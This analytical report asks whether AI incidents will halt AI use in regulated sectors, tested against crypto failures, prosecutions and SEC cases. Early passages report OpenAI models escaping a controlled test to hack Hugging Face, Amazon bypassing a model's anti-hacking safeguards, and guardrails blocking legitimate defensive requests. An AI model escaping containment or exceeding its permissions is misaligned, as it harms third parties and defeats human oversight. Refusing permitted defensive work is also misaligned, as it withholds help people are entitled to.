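# What enforcement after crypto collapses suggests about AI regulation after incidents

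## The claim and the crypto failures used to test it

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are digital tokens that people can own and send to one another without a bank keeping the accounts. Between 2014 and 2022, several of the largest businesses built around them failed. Thieves robbed two exchanges in Japan, a coin designed to stay at one dollar collapsed, and firms that had taken in billions of dollars from customers went bankrupt. Courts, legislators and bank supervisors have been responding since 2014, and the record of their responses now runs to 2026.

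AI has begun to have public failures of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) asks whether this was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some security experts had thought would be needed to make governments act. Some people go further and expect a few visible failures to make banks, hospitals, schools and other regulated organisations stop using AI.

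That expectation has three steps: an incident becomes widely known, regulators or firms react to it, and regulated organisations stop using the technology. An incident here means a publicly known failure that causes loss or harm, or clearly could have. A regulated sector is a field, such as banking, health care, schooling or transport, in which organisations need a licence or answer to a supervisor.

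The chain can break at any point. The Hugging Face break-in made the news immediately, and within a week Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was calling for mandatory independent safety testing. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) described banks putting stricter limits on their own AI agents, systems that act in other software as well as answer questions. There was publicity and a reaction, but those banks kept using agents.

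### Who expects a halt, and who doubts it

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, made a version of the claim to the *Guardian* in 2026. He said that the Hindenburg fire of 1937 destroyed worldwide interest in airships, that the airship "was a dead technology from that point on", and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* gives his examples, such as a deadly software update for self-driving cars or an AI-driven decision that brings down a major company. Wooldridge blames commercial pressure to release products before they have been tested rigorously enough.

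The airship is a slightly misleading example. Aeroplanes were about to do its job faster, and regular transatlantic passenger flights began in 1939, so travellers lost very little by giving up airships. The analogy doesn't show whether a bank or a hospital could replace AI as easily.

Nuclear power is the other common comparison. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (March 2025) argues that one large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI and lead to many restrictive rules. It cites a statistical analysis that associates the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The article also reports that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl in 1986, and that Germany shut all 17 of its reactors after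 Fukushima in 2011.

American utilities had started cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, so the construction figures can make the accident appear responsible for a decline that was already under way. Germany is the clearer case because its government ended a use already in operation.

Others make milder versions of the same argument. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster?* (2025) recommends safety rules now, arguing that failures that accumulate without oversight could lead to an overcorrection like the freeze on nuclear building. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, holds that large accidents, or even credible near misses, could make further scaling of models politically, legally or commercially infeasible. It adds that military and economic competition might override these constraints.

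Futurism, citing *The Economist*, reported that AI industry leaders themselves worry about a Chernobyl-style event. In November 2026, *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) listed safety scares, political blows, financial turmoil and leadership scandals as threats that could derail AI's rise. With all four happening at once, it would be hard to attribute any downturn to safety incidents alone.

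The strong form of the claim is that a few visible failures are enough to make organisations actually stop. None of these writers holds it. Wooldridge describes only a risk. The Just Security article predicts a stall mainly in innovation, and only after a large-scale disaster. *From AGI to ASI* is about building stronger models, not about a hospital using one it already has.

The opposite view comes largely from people who would welcome a halt to the most advanced AI development but doubt that disasters will lead to one. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues against the hope that small disasters will easily win support for AI safety, writing that "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." A historical study in the newsletter The Option Space found that warning shots may not easily lead to international agreements.

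*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, sets out criteria that an incident would have to meet and concludes that quite plausibly none will produce an adequate response. It cites COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths and after which societies did surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. It also argues that if attackers use AI against a power grid or a water utility, defenders will most likely respond by buying more AI. Hugging Face did something close to this in July, when it used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to fight off OpenAI's models because the guardrails on the leading American models kept blocking its defensive requests. This counts against the strong claim, since the victim responded to the incident by using more AI.

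Crypto had its own version of the claim, and we can now check the outcome. *After the Fall, What's Next for Crypto?* (Fang, Fatás and colleagues) presents forecasts that professors at the business school INSEAD made after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Lily Fang, a finance professor, thought the collapse would drive away both retail and institutional interest and that a "deep-freeze period" might follow. Her colleague Jason Davis disagreed, reasoning that failure and even fraud are normal early in a technology's life, before adoption speeds up.

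Fang also observed that crypto ran largely in parallel to mainstream finance. A bank in 2022 could drop its crypto plans and lose little, whereas AI is part of the bank's own operations. Crypto is therefore an easy case for the claim. If regulated organisations did not stop even there, the claim is doubtful for AI, but if they did stop, it would still be unclear whether the claim holds for AI.

### What would count as each outcome

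A halt means organisations stop an existing use or drop a planned one for months or longer. Good evidence would be a dated decision by a bank, hospital group or school district, or by its supervisor, and signs that the use had not resumed months later. Tighter controls on a continuing use do not count as a halt.

A short stoppage doesn't count as a halt either, even a drastic one. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, as Kahn and Forlini recount.

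*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents, has a single category for actions that restrict, pause or limit a system, even if only in one region or one high-risk setting. That suits a catalogue, but it is too broad for this report because it would group a chatbot feature that was taken offline for a week with a diagnostic tool that a hospital permanently abandoned.

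An overreaction is a restriction that is broader or lasts longer than the failure justified. To identify one, we need to know what caused the failure, then check whether the restriction covers firms or activities that did not share that cause, or continues after the cause has been fixed. Suppose an exchange loses its customers' coins because it kept the keys on a server that hackers could reach. Requiring every exchange to move its keys offline fits that failure. Banning all banks from dealing with any crypto business, even one that stores its keys securely, fits much less well, and the extra breadth would need another justification.

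A later reversal does not by itself show that a rule was an overreaction, since a new government may drop a sensible rule for its own reasons. On this definition, Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima were an overreaction only if the German reactors lacked the weakness that led to the accident in Japan, regardless of whether Germans came to regret the closures.

Capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. Proving it requires showing both that firms shaped the rule, through drafting, lobbying or money, and that the public is worse off for it. Accusations usually address only one of these. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that leading labs want complicated safety rules that only they could meet.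 That would be capture if such rules existed, the labs had got them written, and the rules kept out competitors without making anyone safer. An industry's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because honest firms and their customers can both gain from a rule that shuts out thieves.

A rule is durable if it stays in force through a change of government or agency leadership, or through a second failure. A rule that has not yet faced any of these events, such as one made last year under the same government, is untested. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most advanced AI to share safety-test information with the government, failed the test when the Trump administration rescinded it.

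The four outcomes can overlap. A halt may be an overreaction or a proportionate response, and a captured rule may last for decades.

### Exchanges, lenders and stablecoins

An exchange is a business where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency. Most exchanges also hold customers' coins for them, which is called custody. Whoever has a coin's private key, a long secret number that authorises transfers, can send the coin anywhere, and no central authority can reverse the transfer. A customer who leaves coins with an exchange gives up control of them and receives an account balance, which amounts to the exchange's promise to pay.

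Like a bank, a crypto lender takes in customers' coins, pays interest on them, and earns that interest by lending out or investing the coins. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed price, nearly always one US dollar. Some issuers keep a dollar in cash or safe debt for every coin. Algorithmic stablecoins instead rely on a trading mechanism to hold the price.

All three businesses depend on customers not asking for everything back at once. Ordinary banks do too, but they have deposit insurance and a central bank behind them. Crypto had nothing comparable, as Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Why Congress should shoulder some responsibility for the FTX fiasco* the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

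### Theft from custody: Mt. Gox and Coincheck

Mt. Gox, based in Tokyo, was the largest bitcoin exchange in 2011. It kept its customers' wallets and their private keys on a server in Japan, so an intruder who got into the server could move the coins. In *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that two Russian men and their accomplices got into the server around September 2011 and took coins until at least May 2014. They allegedly took at least about 647,000 bitcoins, the vast majority of what customers held. These are allegations in an indictment, and no court had tested them when the office published them in 2023.

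Euromoney's *Japan’s FSA defends approach after Coincheck fraud* gives higher figures for Mt. Gox: 850,000 bitcoins, worth about $450 million at the time, of which 650,000 were still missing when it went to press. The missing 650,000 are probably the same coins as the prosecutors' 647,000, which would be worth about $340 million at Euromoney's implied price of roughly $530 a coin. Euromoney also dates the theft to early 2014, when the public learned of it. If the indictment is right, the largest exchange in the world had been losing its customers' money for more than two years before that.

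Hackers stole coins from Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange, on 26 January 2018. They took 523 million units of a currency called NEM, worth $530 million at that day's rate, according to TRT World's *Japan sanctions Coincheck after massive cryptocurrency heist* (2018). The official figure for the loss was about 58 billion yen. Coincheck suspended trading in everything except bitcoin.

In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Taro Aso* (2018), held the following Tuesday, Aso, the finance minister, said that the regulator had already ordered Coincheck to find the cause, prevent a repeat and protect its customers. It had also asked the other exchanges to check their systems urgently and was considering inspections. Japan had begun writing rules for exchanges after Mt. Gox, and these were its first steps after a second, larger theft. Aso announced no order to stop operating, and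 he spoke of balancing the protection of users against their convenience.

### Terra's run and Celsius's loans

Terra failed without a hack. Terraform Labs issued two coins, a stablecoin called TerraUSD and a second coin called Luna, whose price could move freely. Holders could always swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it, sell the Luna for a dollar and keep two cents. This buying would push the price of TerraUSD back up.

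The arrangement held as long as people wanted Luna. With Luna at $50, swapping a million TerraUSD creates 20,000 new Luna. With Luna at 50 cents, the same swap creates two million, and the price falls further as the new coins reach the market. Once holders suspect this is coming, each has reason to sell before the others do.

In May 2022 they did, and both coins collapsed. Peter Zemsky, another of the INSEAD professors, saw in the collapse elements of governments' past failed attempts to defend exchange-rate pegs. Carpenter reports that it set off a selloff of more than $500 billion across crypto. That figure reflects falling prices across the whole market, including coins with no connection to Terra, so it overstates what Terra's own holders lost.

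The falling prices then exposed firms that had borrowed and lent on the assumption that prices would hold. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund with about $3 billion in assets, collapsed. Two crypto lenders, Celsius Network and Voyager Digital, then went bankrupt.

Celsius's customers saw a balance and an attractive interest rate but little of the loans and investments that funded it, so they could not inspect the risk they were being paid to take. Fang and colleagues identify the underlying weakness as a timing mismatch between deposits and loans. Depositors expect their coins back on demand, while the firm has tied those coins up elsewhere, and poor internal controls make the gap worse. Celsius froze withdrawals in June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy the following month. Like Voyager, it had once managed billions of dollars, which indicates the size of the business but not the exact loss.

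### Misuse of customer money: FTX

Commingling was central to FTX's failure. It means mixing customers' assets with the firm's own so that the firm can spend or lend them. The problem can stay hidden and then become fatal within days. For example, if an exchange holds 100 of customer assets and lends 60 to an affiliate, a company under the same owner, it can still meet withdrawals of up to 40. If customers ask for 50, it cannot pay them all.

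| | Assets kept separate | 60 lent to the affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to customers | 100 | 100 |
| Held by the exchange | 100 | 40 |
| Owed by the affiliate | 0 | 60 |
| Paid out when customers ask for 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Requests left unpaid | 0 | 10 |

The two exchanges look identical from outside on any day when customers try to withdraw less than 40. If they try to withdraw 50, the commingled exchange runs out. Customers at the front of the queue are paid in full, while those behind them and the 50 who never asked are left with a claim on the affiliate.

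If the affiliate can repay only 20 of its 60, the remaining customers, who are owed 60, get back a third of their money. Had the exchange frozen withdrawals before paying anyone, it would have had 60 to cover the 100 it owed, and every customer would have received 60 percent. So even a customer who thinks a rumour is probably false has enough reason to withdraw.

At FTX, the affiliate was Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried founded before he started the exchange in 2019. He told customers that FTX held their deposits in custody, kept them apart from company assets and would not use them. But according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he channelled billions of dollars of deposits to Alameda. He had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically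 unlimited amounts. The money went to investments, property, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans.

FTX's conflict of interest was public before the exchange collapsed. Ilyina-Orak's *Preventing Another FTX* cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article noting that one man ran both the exchange and a firm that traded heavily on it, something US stock markets would not allow. Investors still valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, the exchange held far too little to pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy within days.

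FTX's loss figures are the firmest of the five because they come from a judge's findings. Judge Lewis Kaplan found that customers lost $8 billion, investors in FTX $1.7 billion and lenders to Alameda $1.3 billion, a total of $11 billion, according to Business Insurance's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years for multibillion dollar FTX fraud* (2024). Kaplan refused to reduce Bankman-Fried's sentence for money the bankruptcy might later return to customers. He said that a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins does not earn a discount by repaying people from the winnings.

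## Prosecuting the people responsible

Criminal prosecution was the fastest official reaction to FTX. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and federal prosecutors indicted Bankman-Fried the next month, although Congress had passed no law on how a crypto exchange must treat its customers' money. They could act without such a law because their main charge was wire fraud, an old federal offence that covers schemes to get money or property by lying, carried out by phone, internet or other electronic means. The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried had lied about customers' deposits, not what kind of asset a token is or which agency should license an exchange.

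Federal fraud law does not require the victim to lose money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about painting contracts in Philadelphia, the Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by using a material lie to get a victim to hand over money under a contract, even without meaning to leave the victim worse off. Parker (2026) applied this rule in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the federal appeals court's opinion in the FTX case. In his account, the fraud on FTX's customers happened as soon as their money went to Alameda, however sincerely Bankman-Fried believed he could return it. In the earlier example, an exchange holds 100 of customer assets and lends 60 to its affiliate. If the owner got those deposits by promising never to lend them, he has committed fraud even if the affiliate repays all 60 the next day.

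Prosecutors therefore did not need to wait for the bankruptcy court to work out who had lost what. But they had to prove that the defendant had knowingly lied, which is easier when his colleagues are willing to testify.

### FTX from collapse to appeal

The collapse began on 2 November 2022, when a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet and customers started to withdraw. By August 2023, prosecutors had settled on two charges of wire fraud and five of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. The trial took four weeks.

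Some of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues had agreed to help the prosecutors, and their testimony supplied much of the evidence. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, said he told her to repay Alameda's lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, described the code changes that gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. An Alameda engineer described a secretly recorded staff meeting at which Ellison, when asked who had decided to use customer funds, named Bankman-Fried.

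Bankman-Fried testified that he had believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, so customers would get their money back. He admitted to mistakes and said the biggest by far was that FTX had no dedicated risk management team. By his account, FTX was a badly run company that failed. If the jury had believed him, it would probably have acquitted him of fraud. Instead, it convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023.

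Judge Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried on 28 March 2024, sixteen months after FTX went bankrupt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he received 25 years in prison, three years of supervised release and $11 billion in forfeiture, a court order to give up the proceeds of a crime.

Bankman-Fried's challenges have failed so far. Judge Kaplan denied his motion for a new trial on 28 April 2026 and refused to let him withdraw it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June the appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture, which it put at $11.02 billion. In September he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether prosecutors in this kind of fraud case may present evidence of victims' losses, and whether so large a financial penalty is constitutional,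 according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's reply was due on 16 November.

The petition uses the fact that prosecutors told the jury customers had lost their money for good, while the judge stopped Bankman-Fried from arguing that he had meant to repay it. Parker answered that even if prosecutors had gone too far, the rest of the evidence was overwhelming.

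### Celsius, Terra and Binance

| Defendant | Business | Charged | Conviction | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX, failed November 2022 | December 2022 | Jury verdict, November 2023 | 25 years, March 2024 |
| Alex Mashinsky | Celsius, bankrupt July 2022 | July 2023 | Guilty plea, December 2024 | 12 years, May 2025 |
| Do Kwon | Terra, collapsed May 2022 | March 2023 | Guilty plea, August 2025 | 15 years, December 2025 |
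| Changpeng Zhao | Binance, did not fail | November 2023 | Guilty plea, November 2023 | 4 months, April 2024 |

Mashinsky, the founder of Celsius, told customers their deposits were safe while the company used them to make risky loans and bets. He also misled customers about Celsius's own token, which the company was buying to prop up its price while he sold his holdings. His sentence included forfeiture of about $48 million.

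Kwon's case shows the difference between a bad product and a crime more clearly than any of the others. TerraUSD slipped below a dollar in May 2021, a year before its final collapse, and then recovered. A trading firm had helped to restore the price by buying large amounts of the coin under an arrangement that Kwon kept from the public, but he credited the automatic trading mechanism. Prosecutors could charge him over that false explanation, whereas the coin's weak design alone would not have made him guilty of fraud. His case took longer than Bankman-Fried's mainly because police arrested him in Montenegro, which did not hand him over to the United States until the end of 2024.

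Binance, the largest exchange, had not collapsed, and its case was not about fraud. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to failing to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, operating as an unregistered money transmitter, and breaking US sanctions. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion and stayed open. Zhao, its founder, pleaded guilty to a money-laundering compliance offence, paid a $50 million fine and stepped down as chief executive. These laws were also older than the exchange, although here prosecutors relied on duties that regulators had already extended to crypto firms.

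All three fraud defendants were insiders whose public promises prosecutors could compare with company records. The alleged Mt. Gox thieves were outsiders, and the charges against them became public in 2023, almost twelve years after the alleged break-in.

### What FTX's customers got back

By the summer of 2026 most FTX customers with accepted claims had received more dollars than the exchange owed them on the day it went bankrupt. The FTX Recovery Trust, which pays the company's creditors, distributed about $2.2 billion in March 2026, bringing customers of the main international exchange to 96 percent of their claims and customers of the US exchange to 100 percent. FTX (2026) then announced a fifth payment of about $900 million for 31 July. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) puts the resulting totals at 105 percent for both groups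 of customers, 103 percent for lenders and general creditors, and 120 percent for a class of small claims. These rates apply only to accepted claims, and the estate was still working through disputed ones.

Five percent is poor compensation for a wait of nearly four years, but the larger complaint is about the prices used to value claims. Under bankruptcy rules, the estate values each coin in dollars as of 11 November 2022, when the market was close to its low. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and would have received about $17,700 at the 105 percent rate. When the payouts began in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000. FTX had told customers that they owned bitcoin, and those who saw it that way felt that the estate had paid them less than a fifth of what they were owed.

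The argument for using the 2022 prices is that FTX did not have the bitcoin. John Ray, who took over as FTX's chief executive, told Kaplan that the main exchange held only 105 bitcoins when it failed but owed customers nearly 100,000. Revaluing the claims would only have moved money from some customers to others.

Suppose an estate has $210 to share between two customers. One held $100 in cash, and the other held coins worth $100 at the bankruptcy and $500 later. At bankruptcy-date prices, each receives $105. At the later prices, the claims total $600 and the estate can pay 35 cents on the dollar, so the cash customer gets $35 and the coin customer gets $175. Valuing both claims at the bankruptcy date treats the customers equally as creditors but ignores what the coin customer believed he was buying.

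The estate also had some luck, because FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, the AI company, and the estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculates the $117.6 billion by applying FTX's old stake to a hypothetical valuation of $1.5 trillion, without adjusting for shares issued since. Bankman-Fried has argued that such gains support his defence, but the appeals court held that the investments' later gains have no bearing on whether he committed fraud.

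The repayments did not reduce the forfeiture either. Its size depends on what Bankman-Fried obtained through the crimes, and Parker classed it as punishment, separate from compensation. But Kaplan authorised the government to compensate victims with whatever it recovers through forfeiture.

### Clemency

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. Zhao had already served his four months, so the pardon cleared his record without shortening his time in prison. It did not cover the company. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, groups it with clemency for two other crypto figures: Arthur Hayes, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, and Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road.

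Bankman-Fried applied for a pardon of his own in June 2026, days before he lost his appeal. White points out that he oddly chose the form for a pardon after completion of sentence, which would restore rights such as voting but would not release him from prison. White thinks his chances are poor because, unlike the other three, he has no support from the crypto industry and probably no money to help Trump. His offence was also different. Courts had convicted Hayes and Zhao of failing to run proper checks against money laundering, and Ulbricht of running an illegal market, but none of the three had taken customers' deposits under false pretences. Four cases are too few to show whether pardons depend on the offence or on the industry's backing.

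A pardon cancels federal punishment but not private claims. In July 2026 a bankruptcy judge let the FTX estate continue suing Binance and Zhao for $1.76 billion, as Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed* reports, although she dismissed some of the claims. Binance was FTX's first investor, and the estate wants to recover what FTX paid in 2021 to buy back Binance's shares.

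### Did the convictions spare the industry or delay new rules?

One interpretation of these cases is that they satisfied the public's demand for action, so officials left the rest of the industry alone, and some evidence supports it. Attorney General Merrick Garland, commenting on Bankman-Fried's sentence, described crypto as a "shiny new thing" that a criminal had tried to hide behind, which puts the blame on the man. The industry refused to support Bankman-Fried, and it gains if people remember FTX as one person's crime. Binance survived its guilty plea, which shows that prosecutors could punish the largest exchange in the world without closing it.

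The timing is evidence against this, however. If the arrest had satisfied officials, they would probably have eased off other crypto firms in 2023. Instead, bank supervisors warned banks about crypto within weeks of the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the two largest exchanges in June. The pressure continued after Bankman-Fried's conviction in November and lifted in 2025, after a change of president.

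The other interpretation is that the prosecutions delayed structural rules, such as a legal duty to keep customers' coins separate or a ban on running an exchange and a trading firm together. In 2025, Ilyina-Orak was still calling for comprehensive federal legislation modeled on the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Prosecutors never charged Lehman's executives. Congress therefore acted faster after the collapse that sent nobody to prison, as this interpretation predicts.

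But Lehman's failure was part of a crisis that cost millions of people their jobs, whereas the damage from FTX stayed mostly inside crypto. And the most relevant bill, a 2022 Senate proposal to regulate crypto exchanges, expired in January 2023, ten months before Bankman-Fried was convicted. He had been one of its main supporters, and his disgrace made it hard for anyone else to champion. The scandal may well have delayed regulation, but his conviction can't have been what stopped this bill.

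In Japan, prosecution and regulation went together. Police arrested Mark Karpelès, the head of Mt. Gox, in August 2015, and parliament passed a registration law for exchanges in 2016, so his arrest evidently did not make legislators feel that the matter was closed. In 2019, a court convicted him of falsifying records and acquitted him of embezzlement.

### AI incidents and the missing culprit

Most of the crypto prosecutions depended on a person who had lied, and many AI incidents have no such person. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they did something for which a human hacker could go to prison, but the main federal computer-crime law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who intended the break-in. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do, but usually only if an employee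 committed the crime. Bankman-Fried claimed at trial that he had only managed risk badly, and that would be true of OpenAI's staff if they were merely careless in designing the test.

A 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on the person operating an automated system. On 18 March, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention and listed Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing cause.

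In March 2019 the county prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her failure was easy to describe to a jury because her job was to watch the road and she didn't do it. The decisions about braking and pedestrian detection were spread among engineers and managers, and it would have been much harder to prove that any one of them had been criminally negligent. The conviction came more than five years after the death, a longer gap than in any of the crypto cases in the table.

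Criminal cases against companies or executives over AI have been about false statements. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that let it avoid a conviction if it kept to the terms. The charge did not cover the driving. In April 2025 federal prosecutors brought an ordinary fraud case against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They allege that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines did most of them by hand.

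Prosecutors can also charge a person who uses AI as a tool, though they may not win. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, but a state jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

An AI company would be most exposed to prosecution if it lied about its safeguards to win business. If executives sold a hospital a diagnostic system by citing safety tests they knew nobody had run, prosecutors could charge them under the wire fraud law they used against Kwon, even if the system had not harmed a patient. If the tests were real but missed a dangerous fault, fraud law would be of little use to prosecutors.

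## Suing firms under old law

Fraud prosecutors have to prove that someone lied, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees markets in shares, bonds and other investments, often does not. A company that offers securities to the public must generally register them with the SEC and disclose the risks, and a business that runs a market in securities must register as an exchange. Skipping registration is illegal even if nobody lied or lost money. The SEC could therefore sue a crypto firm that was solvent and popular, if it could show that the tokens involved were securities.

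Enforcement under existing law means that an agency applies an older statute to a new technology by bringing cases. In the crypto cases, the statute dates from 1933. Its definition of a security covers shares, bonds and a long list of other instruments, including the "investment contract", a term Congress left undefined.

### The Howey test, applied to XRP

The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in 1946, in a dispute over Florida orange groves. The W. J. Howey Company sold visitors narrow strips of its groves and offered them a contract under which a related company would tend the trees, pool the fruit and share out the profits. Although the buyers owned land on paper, the Court found that they had entered an investment contract, because most of them had no means of farming their strips and were paying for a share in Howey's business.

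The law firm Greenberg Traurig breaks the Court's test into three parts. A person must invest money, the money must go into a common enterprise, and the person must have been led to expect profits solely from the efforts of the promoter or someone else. Later courts have not taken "solely" literally. If someone buys a grove and farms it himself, the purchase fails the test on the third part, because the profit depends on his own work.

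XRP is a token that Ripple Labs, a payments company in San Francisco, sold to help fund its business. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, almost two years before FTX failed. A hedge fund that bought XRP from Ripple under a written contract was investing money. Ripple pooled that money with other buyers' money and spent it on finding uses for XRP, so the buyers gained or lost together in a common enterprise. The fund could expect a profit only if Ripple succeeded. Judge Analisa Torres found that reasonable investors in that position would have bought XRP expecting to "derive profits from Ripple's efforts", as quoted by Blockworks. These sales therefore met every part of the legal test for a security, and Ripple had broken the law by not registering them.

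Ripple also sold XRP on exchanges, but Torres ruled in July 2023 that, under the same test, those sales were not sales of securities. The trades were blind, so a buyer could not know whether the money went to Ripple or to another seller. According to Steptoe, another law firm, Ripple's own sales had made up less than 1 percent of worldwide XRP trading since 2017, so nearly everyone who bought on an exchange put no money into Ripple. Torres found that these buyers could not reasonably expect Ripple to use their money to raise the price.

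The test therefore applies to each sale, and the same token can pass it in one sale and fail in another. The ruling had the odd result that securities law protected hedge funds but not members of the public. Its reasoning is also open to doubt, because someone who buys XRP on an exchange may well be counting on Ripple to make it more valuable, whoever receives the payment. Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court rejected Torres's distinction 18 days later, in the SEC's case against Terraform.

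### The suits against the exchanges

The SEC sued Binance on 5 June 2023, Coinbase on 6 June and Kraken on 20 November. It accused all three of running unregistered exchanges, brokers and clearing agencies. A broker places customers' orders, an exchange matches them, and a clearing agency settles the trades and holds the assets. In stock markets, separate firms usually do these jobs. *Opinion and Order* (Failla, 2024), the ruling in the Coinbase case, notes that Coinbase did not dispute that its platform combined them.

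FTX's customers would have been much safer if an independent firm had held their coins. The SEC alleged that Binance and Kraken had mixed customers' assets with their own, the practice central to FTX's failure, but it did not accuse Coinbase of misusing customers' assets.

The exchanges' main defence was that an investment contract requires an actual contract, and somebody who buys a token on an exchange has none with the company that created it. Fortune (2024) reported that Kraken made the same argument as the other two exchanges. Judge Katherine Polk Failla disagreed. She held that trades in the 13 tokens the SEC had picked as examples "fall comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for nearly eighty years. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the SEC's factual claims were true.

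Failla also let the SEC pursue its claim over Coinbase's staking service, in which the company pooled customers' coins, committed them to helping run a blockchain, and kept 25 or 35 percent of the rewards. She dismissed the claim about Coinbase Wallet, an app that lets customers hold their own coins.

| Firm | SEC sued | Main ruling | How the SEC's case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | December 2020 | July 2023: sales to institutions broke the law, sales on exchanges did not | Final judgment in August 2024, with a penalty of $125 million |
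| Binance | June 2023 | June 2024: most claims could go on, but not the one about resales of Binance's own token | SEC dropped it on 29 May 2025 |
| Coinbase | June 2023 | March 2024: most claims could go on | SEC dropped it on 27 February 2025 |
| Kraken | November 2023 | August 2024: the case could go on | SEC dropped it on 27 March 2025 |

The SEC was mostly winning these cases when it dropped them, but no appeals court had ruled on whether the Howey test covers trades between strangers on an exchange. On 7 January 2025 Failla allowed Coinbase to seek an early appeal on that question, according to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*. The SEC ended the case seven weeks later, before the appeals court ruled. But private plaintiffs can sue under the same laws, and in July 2026, the date of Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order*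 (2026), Coinbase was still defending a class action over the tokens it lists.

All three exchanges stayed open throughout, but the SEC did stop one service. In February 2023, nine months before the larger suit, Kraken paid $30 million to settle a separate case and ended staking for American customers. That was a halt by this report's definition. It lasted almost two years, until Kraken brought staking back in most states in January 2025, days after the change of president.

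### How many cases the SEC brought

The consultancy Cornerstone Research counts the SEC's crypto cases by calendar year, including both lawsuits and proceedings inside the agency. Its *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* provides the figures up to 2024, and its *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* provides the 2025 figure.

| Year | SEC crypto actions |
|---|---|
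| 2021 | 20 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 47 |
| 2024 | 33 |
| 2025 | 13 |
| 2026 | no full-year count yet |

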